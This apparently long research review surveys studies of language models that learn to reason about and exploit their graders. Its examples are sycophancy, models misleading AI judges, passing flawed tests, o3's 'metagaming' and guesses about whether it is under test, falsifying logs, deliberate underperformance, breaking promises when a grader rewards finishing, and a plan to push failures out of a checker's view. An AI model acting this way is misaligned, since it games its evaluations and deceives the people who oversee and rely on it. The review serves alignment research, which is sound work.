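What the model learned about its users depended on what it could observe. When it had little information about who wanted validation, it adopted one lower standard for everyone, which doesn't require representing different kinds of user. When users' goals were visible, it responded to them. Differences between raters affected the model's choices only when it could detect them, which supports the view that modelling depends on the structure of the decision.

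Zhang and colleagues also replaced the stated goals with arbitrary tags. In their single run of this test, the model did not learn to treat users with different tags differently, but training also went differently in other ways, so they consider the question open. With enough training, a model should be able to learn by trial and error to use any reliable tag, so if it could learn only from meaningful descriptions, it would probably be using information about people that it already had.

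Real people's approval has similar effects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect reward with models rewarded only for correct answers. It concludes that the imperfect reward led models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers. The models rewarded for correctness did this less, but people's approval of their answers rose only slightly or even fell.

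OpenAI encountered the problem in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. The episode is not evidence that GPT-4o represented the ratings, because a lower threshold for praising or agreeing with any user would be enough to explain this behaviour.

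### Exploiting an unfamiliar judge

Trial and error seems less able to explain how a system could exploit a judge that had no part in its training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a small judge that reasons before scoring. They checked the results with a second, much larger judge, whose scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. They found that the model had stopped doing the tasks and was misleading the judge into giving it high scores.

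The same behaviour worked on a public benchmark with a third judge, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the model's answers over those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time, even though it compared answers in pairs and the training judge had scored them one at a time.

But the model didn't need any information about GPT-4.1 to mislead it. An answer that exploits a weakness in one judge will also work on another judge with the same weakness. Another of the paper's results supports this explanation. The small judge had learned by imitating the larger judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained small judges without this imitation, models still learned to exploit them, but the models' answers no longer got high scores from the larger judge.

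In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to exploit the tests in one programming environment did the same on other programming benchmarks, though they succeeded less often on harder problems. The benchmarks may check programs in much the same way as the first environment, in which case a habit learned there could also work on them.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain as a fixed trick. Researchers trained a model to find loopholes in historical regulations, then tested it on unfamiliar sets of invented rules. The best version of the model beat models trained directly on those kinds of rules by more than 15 percentage points in the share of loopholes found. Different rules presumably have different loopholes, so the model seems to have learned a general skill. That skill would be useful for exploiting graders, but finding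 loopholes in a set of rules, as a tax lawyer does, doesn't require knowing that the rules determine one's own reward.

If a system exploited an unfamiliar grader on its first attempt, using behaviour that had never brought it reward, that would be stronger evidence that it had worked out something about the grader, though it still might not know that it was in training.

### Predicting a test program's verdict

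In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the best evidence here that training can teach a model about its own grader. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it when its programs passed an incomplete set of tests with three known flaws. The model received only each problem's description, never the tests. By the end of training, 86% of its programs passed these tests, but only 12% passed a complete set.

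Throughout training, the researchers also gave the model a fixed set of programs. They asked it whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how a wrong program might pass. Other language models graded its answers. The model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict test results from about step 47, and explain the tests' flaws from about step 103. It did not regularly exploit those flaws until about step 164.

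These questions stated that a test program existed, so the model's answers don't show that it used such information when it wrote programs. Beigi and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of activity inside the network that correlated with each ability. When they removed these patterns, the model exploited the tests 26 percentage points less often, while its accuracy on coding tasks with no test program fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing random patterns had a smaller effect. But removing the correlated patterns also made the model fail the tests more often in ordinary ways, so these patterns affect more than exploitation.

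At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with only one of the three flaws still open, without telling it about the change. Within 60 steps, the remaining flaw accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's exploits. Trial and error can explain much of this, since the model was already exploiting the tests in about 40% of its attempts and training could simply reinforce whatever still worked. But each copy became better at explaining its remaining flaw 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit that flaw more often, which suggests that it was learning about the tests and not just acquiring a new habit.

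The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests. Its exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could explain the flaws almost as well as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, it started exploiting them regularly again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who looked only at its behaviour before then could have wrongly concluded that it no longer had any information about the flaws.

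These experiments are good evidence of a reward-process model, because the network encoded whether a program would pass the tests separately from whether it would solve the problem. The evidence for situational awareness is weaker. In one example from late in training, the model acknowledged that its program didn't solve the problem and submitted it anyway because it expected the program to pass the tests. It had therefore connected the tests with its own work. But a person in a programming contest could reason the same way, and the model did not need to know that the test results would change its weights.

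## Does reinforcement learning make language models reason about their graders?

Beigi and colleagues had to ask their model what it had learned about its tests. Other models mention graders unprompted while they work on a task. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced how this reasoning developed in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from a period of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable. No safety training had happened yet, so it can't have caused the changes they found.

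### What counts as metagaming

In tabletop games, metagaming means using information from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, when they gave o3 an impossible coding task, it reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after submission and whether they would detect how it had gotten around the requirements. Reasoning about scoring doesn't count as metagaming if the task fully explains how its scoring works.

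A model can metagame without asking whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch a violation, which would be a bad reason in all three settings. A model might also recognize a test of alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Metagaming therefore shows that a model is reasoning about some grader or overseer, but not that it has situational awareness or an accurate model of its reward process. In one transcript, o3 guessed at how its answer would score and called the setting both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

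To detect metagaming, the researchers used an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They also made measures for particular tasks, such as how many different things the model suggested might bring reward. They had to read many transcripts themselves because the model used words in unusual ways. As training went on, it wrote terms like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to something outside the scenario.

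### The increase during training

Although OpenAI did not train the model on alignment tests during this period, the share of these tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this at any checkpoint on capability tests, which were difficult engineering tasks, so it had not simply started to suspect an alignment test in every task. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

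When the researchers asked the model after training to tell tests from real use, it was not significantly better at this than before. Training seems to have made it think more readily about whether it is being tested. This would be expected if pretraining had already supplied most of the relevant information and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to use it.

In a task where the model had to record measurements above a permitted limit, and could avoid penalties by falsifying the log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. The increase in this task therefore didn't come from the model simply writing more about everything.

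Another task tested whether the model would deliberately do badly. The researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold. In a second version, they told it that developers would not deploy it if it scored *below* the threshold. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, although the researchers told the model about the evaluation in both. In the first version, the model has to work out whether the evaluators want correct answers or are checking whether it will hide its ability, while in the second, answering well is the obvious choice under almost any theory of what they want. So the model reasoned more about the evaluation when its conclusion could change its answer.

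More metagaming did not consistently make the model behave better or worse. In one task, it filled in a private survey that would determine what upgrades it received, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could refuse the upgrades. Over training, it considered more kinds of oversight and more theories about what the task rewarded, but its rate of misbehavior fluctuated with no significant net change.

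It also searched its working environment for a supposed grader more often. Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare across all its training tasks in this period, so metagaming probably did not spread because it helped the model cheat. It may have spread because guessing what hidden tests will check can also help with honest work, for example by reminding a programmer of a forgotten case, or merely because it happened to accompany good reasoning. To decide between these explanations, one would have to suppress the metagaming and see whether reward fell. Anthropic later did something similar with one of its own models.

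More recent training runs at OpenAI also increased reasoning about the reward process, so the result isn't limited to o3. This reasoning rose again when researchers gave more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, but they haven't studied this in depth.

### How much the transcripts can show

Critics object that the line between the scenario and what lies outside it exists only in the researchers' minds. A language model receives text, and any competent reader guesses who wrote a text and why. If a scenario puts odd pressure on the model to falsify a log, noticing that it looks like a test is part of reading it well.

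Critics can also point out that the model's ideas about its graders are often poor. Across the five tasks that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is a real organisation, but the model seemed to use its name for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In another transcript, the model had to say whether a question was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour, and it answered incorrectly.

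Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept much of this. They say that metagaming is harmless in itself and probably useful in many situations, and that one can't read the model's reason for misbehaving directly from its chain of thought. They tried to influence the model by strengthening or weakening patterns of internal activity that distinguish tests from real use. The results were mixed, and in some cases misbehaviour disappeared whether they strengthened or weakened the patterns. They think this supports their view that "test or real use?" is the wrong description of what this model was reasoning about.

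Reading comprehension explains why a model might metagame at all, but not why metagaming increased, because the researchers gave every checkpoint the same scenarios. Some effect of training has to account for the increase.

The model's mistakes are a stronger objection, because they show that it often lacked an accurate picture of how it would be scored. But training can favour reasoning about graders if that reasoning helps on average, even if it fails on an unfamiliar test. This could be how the model came to believe, mistakenly, that an alignment test rewards following every instruction, since following instructions presumably brought reward on most of its training tasks.

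### A choice between an instruction and a reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment on o3 that avoids the question of whether a scenario is real. The prompt contains an instruction and a "reward" field, which hints that an odd number will earn reward even though it violates the instruction. The researchers measured how often an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released gave an odd number.

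The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often the model followed the hint, but for each wording the late checkpoint followed it more often than either of the other two checkpoints. The model ignored the same hint when the field had a negative label such as "cost" or "loss", or the less obviously negative "evaluation". This is evidence against the explanation that the hint was so conspicuous that the model assumed it was supposed to use it. Over training, the model became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". It therefore distinguished between things an agent would want more of and things it would want less of, and it treated several words for reward alike.

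The researchers then wrote the hint in brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and still followed it. It also sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it, so it wasn't just confused about what they wanted.

Warnings about oversight had less effect than one might expect. One version of the prompt said that a certain percentage of responses must be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. Higher percentages had some effect, but the model still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. This can be rational. If a model expects only odd numbers to earn reward, it loses no reward by giving one, even with a 99% chance of a check, unless the check leads to some further penalty. Another version said that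 a human would review the model's reasoning after any violation. The late checkpoint sometimes reasoned that this was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

Compared with the longer transcripts, this experiment is better evidence that training made the model more inclined to pursue what it took to be reward. A habit of following anything labelled "reward" could explain part of the result, but the habit would have to extend to several other words, exclude the negative ones, and persist when the model had to decode an obscure language. But the experiment shows little about whether the model would infer on its own that a grader exists, because the prompt makes this almost explicit.

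Researchers disagree about what kind of reward-seeking this is. One commenter argues that a schemer, or a model that wanted influence after deployment, would not expose itself over something so trivial, so this model probably just wants reward in the current episode. One of the researchers replies that a schemer might not consider such a small offence risky, because it would be very unlikely to make developers retrain or withhold the model. The researcher adds that the model's guesses about what the developers want it to think they want often make its reasoning so convoluted that it fits almost any interpretation, and thinks nobody can yet tell which kind of reward-seeker the model is.

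### After safety training

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Metagaming at the end of capabilities training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Safety training clearly changed the model's behaviour in the log task, where misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. But in the task where a high score would block deployment, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

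They also explain how metagaming could survive safety training. Suppose a model assumes that a task rewards following every instruction, and safety training penalizes it for following a harmful one. The model could learn to care about the harm, or it could keep trying to satisfy the grader and revise its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Both would improve its score, and the second may be the smaller change.

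Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about one in 10,000 sampled conversations from recent internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about three in 10,000 sampled ChatGPT responses. The two figures come from different models and aren't comparable. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in deployment. These figures cover only the metagaming that a model writes down and a monitor notices, so the true rates could be much higher.

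### Looking inside the network

Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders in its models, including reasoning that they do not write down. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a language model released in May, first describes the written cases. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that in about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In one early example, the model was adding a post to a business's scheduling program. Nothing in the task said that anyone would grade the result, but the model listed what "the grader" would probably check, such as the discount code, the link and the absence of hashtags.

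In one case from internal use, a language model was checking the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and kept telling it to continue because some tests had failed. Opus 4.8 opened the program that produced these messages and decided that the checker was wrong. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part the checker could read. This is an unusually clear example of modeling how a grader works, since the plan depends on what information reaches the grader. But Opus 4.8 had read the program's code, and this checker was not the source of its training reward.

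To find unwritten reasoning, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short English descriptions. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and a second model judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader even though neither the prompt nor the trained model's written output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, the trained model seemed to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader, though this figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading.

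Anthropic says that the 5% could be too low, because the tool examined so few tokens. If 1% of the tokens in an episode reflected awareness of a grader, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. But false positives could make the figure too high. If one flagged token is enough to count an episode, and the method wrongly flags one token in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of episodes even if the model never thought about graders. Other experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the tool's descriptions are not just made up, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

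Anthropic calls speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the training of Opus 4.8. It found no clear written examples of this in the final model, which also misled users about its own work less often than earlier models did. However, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, review a draft of these findings, and the review noted that no evaluation had specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

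### Suppressing awareness of the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, goes further by testing whether such awareness affects behaviour. The researchers used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. They sorted its coding tasks by how likely it was that a model could exploit the graders. In the high-risk tasks, the graders were AI models.

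Awareness of a grader was much more common in the high-risk tasks, and signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader appeared almost only there. Mostly the descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed. Both kinds of awareness increased over training in the high-risk tasks, and a monitor also found the model referring to nonexistent guidelines more often. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did, so someone who read only the model's text would have missed most of this awareness.

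Autoencoders can produce false descriptions, so the researchers checked the results with a second method. They recorded the network's activity on "The Assistant is writing code:" and on similar phrases which added that the code was for a training episode and would be graded. The difference gave them a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to grading. Activity lay further along this direction in episodes that the autoencoder had identified as grader-aware. This makes it less likely that the autoencoder's descriptions were entirely made up, although the researchers failed to find grader awareness with a third method, sparse autoencoders.

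They then ran the model on high-risk tasks while weakening its activity along directions of this kind. When presenting its work, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. The reward fell most when the researchers weakened activity along the direction most specific to exploiting an AI judge. The model's overall approach to the coding problems changed little.

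A habit was enough to explain the earlier experiment, where a model began ending its answers with claims to have followed instructions. Here the habits depended partly on an internal representation of grading, which helped the model earn reward. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can make use of a model's awareness of its grader.

This evidence still doesn't show that the model worked out what each grader rewarded. Awareness of grading could act as a cue that triggers a fixed set of habits. Weakening the cue would then weaken the habits, even if the model had no information about what the grader rewards. A better test would change what a model believes its grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match, as researchers have tried to do with the o3 checkpoints.

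Other cues also matter. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and reward fell, but awareness of the grader declined only modestly. Awareness was low in transcripts from actual use inside Anthropic.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports a comparable experiment. On 100 coding tasks scored by hidden tests, steering a model towards or away from a representation of automated grading did not significantly change its success. When the researchers steered it strongly away on another set of problems, it more often produced badly formatted answers, or warm, chatty replies that discussed the problem without giving a definite answer. This fits Anthropic's finding that such representations affect presentation more than problem-solving ability.

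### Which view expected this

Cotra (2022) and Carlsmith (2023) argued that training could lead capable systems to reason about what their graders reward. Their arguments fall under the view that varied training favours such reasoning without requiring it, and this view fits the o3 results best. Metagaming increased during capabilities training and appeared in alignment tests that were not part of that training, but was still absent from many responses. Meinke's mathematical model also fits these results, though similar observations partly prompted it.

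The variety of the training is a plausible cause of the increase in metagaming, but OpenAI's comparison of checkpoints can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of training. Nobody has trained a comparable model on a narrow range of tasks to see whether it metagames less.

The view that modelling depends on the structure of the decision better explains where the reasoning appeared. Reasoning about the evaluation increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. Similarly, Claude's awareness of graders was concentrated in tasks where the graders were easier to exploit.

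The results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves reward unrepresented, since the late o3 checkpoint pursued reward under several names. They count less against the view of Turner, who allowed that a pretrained language model might be different. The odd-number experiment is harder to reconcile with Turner's prediction that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a system that pursues reward. But Turner's definition requires a reliable preference for reward over the task, and the checkpoint did not always follow the hint.

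This evidence gives little support to the view that broad competence requires a model of the reward process. The theorems behind that view concern information that a policy must contain, and a model could have that information without ever reasoning about a grader. Neither the episodes that show grader awareness nor the many that lack it therefore test the theorems.

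## Do beliefs about the grader change what models do?

Anthropic's experiments did not show whether awareness of a grader merely triggers fixed habits or models act on what they believe the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints of o3 and on several other models.

The researchers define a model as seeking reward to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns the grader's approval. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring program of a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use. High reward alone doesn't make a model a reward-seeker, since a look-up table can earn it. The researchers measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. The chatbot that had only two rules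 about coloured stamps would score zero, because new information about the raters' preferences would change neither rule.

The definition covers a model that seeks approval, whether for its own sake or to gain influence later. It applies to one kind of task at a time, so a model could seek reward when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for this measurement. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%.

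### Implanting a belief

A model might not believe a statement about the grader that it reads in a prompt, especially if the statement is false and rather odd. The researchers needed models to hold such beliefs, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of quotation mark. A capable model might also suspect a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this choice. In another, a model decided that a stated grader preference was a trap. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), concludes that experiments of this kind can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

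The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and forum threads as if the chosen belief were true, then trained the model under study to predict them, much as in pretraining. The documents described what someone prefers or rewards, but they never showed an AI system acting on that information, because the model could then have copied the system's behaviour.

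The documents covered four "authorities": an automated grader that OpenAI uses in training, the worldwide users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and the European Union, through an invented law. The researchers expected the law to matter least and included it as a control. The preferences concerned three choices of style in the programming language Python:

- building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension, or with a loop;
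- single or double quotation marks;
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping as soon as something goes wrong.

The researchers chose these features because they are neutral, with no correct answer, so a model has little reason of its own to switch from one to the other.

### Why one authority was not enough

In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained one copy of each model on documents in which a single authority prefers comprehensions and another copy on documents in which the same authority prefers loops, then compared how often the two copies wrote comprehensions. The test failed on models that they had trained to please a known authority, because the difference was about the same whichever authority the documents described.

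The models' reasoning showed that this happened because a new belief about one authority changed what they believed about another, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law requires comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want its code to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Belief transfer needn't be a mistake. If the grader rewards comprehensions, a model that cares only about its users might infer that the users like them. It would then write what the grader rewards without being a reward-seeker.

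The solution was to give two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers a feature, such as comprehensions, and that another authority prefers the alternative. A second copy reads the reverse. Each copy trains on about 4,600 documents per authority, with almost exactly the same amount of text for each. If $p_1$ is the proportion of the first copy's programs that have the feature, and $p_2$ is the proportion for the second copy, the gap is the difference between their log-odds:

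$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other authority.

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 for the first copy and 1 to 1 for the second, so the gap in log-odds is $\ln 4-\ln 1\approx1.4$. If the copies instead use a feature 98% and 92.5% of the time, the difference is only 5.5 percentage points, but the odds again differ by a factor of about four, so the gap is again about 1.4. Log-odds can therefore be used to compare features that start from very different rates. To avoid infinite values, the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it, so 300 out of 300 counts as 301 out of 302.

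The gap compares two influences, so a gap of zero could mean that the two authorities matter equally or that neither matters. Each pairing rules out only one kind of belief transfer. When the documents set the grader against European law, a model that aims to please users could still do what the grader prefers because it predicts that users prefer it too. Only the pairing of grader and users tests that explanation, so a case for reward-seeking needs positive gaps in several pairings.

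### Models trained to please a known authority

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the researchers trained three models to please an authority they had chosen. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tasks whose files contained conflicting requests from the grader, the users and the leadership, and instructed it to side with one of them. They kept the attempts in which it complied, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim, and finetuned a copy on the results.

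On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the documents said the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when they said the reverse. The same documents could therefore shift one model towards the leadership's preference and another towards the grader's. This counts against the shallow explanation that coding tasks remind any model of documents about coding graders, and the model then imitates the style those documents mention.

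The method worked less well with the model trained to please users, which favoured the grader slightly over users on three of four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and training shifted it towards users on all four sets. They also say that this model had learned its aim least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority only 82% of the time, while the other two models named their own authorities 94% and 99% of the time. This second explanation is weak, because on new tasks with conflicting requests the model followed users 72% of the time, slightly more often than the other two followed their authorities.

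The check therefore supports comparisons of one model before and after training more than it supports the size of any single gap. It is also a fairly easy check, because the three models had learned from examples that reason openly about pleasing someone. The researchers accept that this probably taught the models surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

### The trend across o3's training

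The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run in which metagaming had increased. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions. Each copy did 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets put the model in a morally awkward position, such as writing code for a compliance report on aircraft that exceed a legal limit, but in this experiment the researchers looked only at the code's style.

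Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. This held for all three authorities paired against the grader, with an estimated probability of growth of 1.000 in each case. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little or not at all. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority, those gaps should have grown too.

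The increase was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on a set of ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The dilemmas and longer exercises may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often while doing them.

Recall may also have contributed to the trend. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader prefers single quotation marks but not that the leadership prefers double ones, and it used single ones. A model can side with the grader because it prefers the grader's approval or because the grader is the authority it recalls. Training had made o3 think about graders more readily, so both could have contributed. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that longer reasoning gives a model more chances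 to recall the documents, and found that none accounted for the increase.

### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The new documents described situations in which a rule prevents an AI system from finishing a task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing at all costs, even by secretly breaking the rule, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while OpenAI's leadership demands finishing at all costs.

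They then gave the models a programming task that required a file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
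|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise (a log-odds gap of about 0.75) and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70 (a gap of about 4.2). A second test, in which the model incurred a penalty unless it falsified a report, gave a similar pattern.

This is the best evidence so far against the suggestion that grading acts only as a cue for fixed habits. Both versions of the documents mention a grader, and the task is the same, but the versions differ in who is said to want what. The late checkpoint's behaviour followed what the grader was said to want.

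In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, whether or not the task gets done. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but reasoned that the unit tests would fail and the grader would mark the attempt down, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

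The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both versions of the documents lowered its rate of promise-breaking well below the rate before finetuning. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. That wouldn't explain the difference between the two versions, but the drop means that neither 40% nor 24% reflects how the original checkpoint would behave.

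The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Nearly all of the gap came from the version in which the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the checkpoint already acted as if finishing was what counted, which is presumably true of most coding tasks with automatic tests. It also means that tests of honesty could be misleading, because a model like this might behave honestly only while it believes that honesty is rewarded.

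### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two further models for the study, based on gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both had learned through reinforcement learning on coding tasks to get around the tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in this training.

A model that had learned to edit test files only as a habit, without representing a grader, would have no reason to write comprehensions after reading that a grader likes them. But on the short Python problems, the gap in favour of the style the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the model based on it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These figures are averages over the three authorities that opposed the grader. The larger rise for gpt-oss-120b fits the earlier impression of Redwood's researchers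 that training had affected that model more strongly.

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so this is good evidence that the training made the models more responsive to graders in general. Both models became more sensitive to what an unrelated grader would reward, even though they trained only on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Perhaps training can have this effect without much variety if the grader reliably rewards something other than the intended task. However, both models had already been through broad training, and gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader from the start, so the narrow training may have strengthened a tendency that broader training had created.

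### Weaknesses of the method

The documents may change more than the intended belief. After finetuning, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model. It still cheated by writing code that gave a special answer to an impossible test, which it passed 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the tendency to cheat survived, but they did not test the models on a broad range of unrelated tasks before and after finetuning.

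Models also failed to use implanted beliefs that they could report when asked. On the promise-breaking task, Kimi K2.5's reasoning mentioned the documents' claims about error handling in only about 1% of attempts, and the model almost never wrote code that catches errors, whichever approach the documents favoured. A small gap may therefore mean that a model isn't trying to satisfy the grader, or that it didn't recall the documents. The researchers had to revise the training procedure and the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they say this would make a null result on an unfamiliar model ambiguous.

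Differences between the documents could bias the results toward one authority, for instance if the claims about the grader were easier to believe. The researchers argue that this can't explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same text. That holds if the bias is constant, but the bias could grow with training if later checkpoints are better at telling plausible claims from implausible ones. The flat gaps between the other authorities make this less likely, but they don't rule out a problem specific to the documents about the grader.

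Most of the reported rates come from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell between 82% and 86%. This narrow range is reassuring, although the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

The scope is narrow too. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The list of authorities leaves out some that might matter more to a model than the grader does, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. A more capable model might also notice an implanted belief and hide how it would otherwise act.

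### One added line about testing

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a much simpler experiment, which changes a model's beliefs through the prompt. Two recent Anthropic models did a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%.

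The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Its original title described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid", but after a comment from another researcher, Tim Hua, peralice changed the title and expressed doubt about that description. The experiment used only one line and one environment. Of several changes in an earlier test, peralice chose that line because it had seemed the most telling.

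Even if the numbers hold up, they are ambiguous in the same way as the preliminary experiments with a single authority. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it expected a grader to penalize cheating, or because it took the line as a hint that the user cared about how it did the task, not only about the result. A contrasting line would help separate these explanations, for example one stating that the benchmark scores only the final result but the user wants no shortcuts. The result for Fable 5.1 also does not show that it lacked a representation of a grader. It could have disbelieved the line, or assumed that a benchmark rewards success regardless of the method.

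In other observations by peralice, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments of a benchmark built to tempt models. However, in some cases that looked like errors by the benchmark's graders, it had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on a programming task from a different benchmark, which had real flaws in its scoring. So the model may have recognized artificial temptations in particular, which it could do without knowing much about how any grader works.

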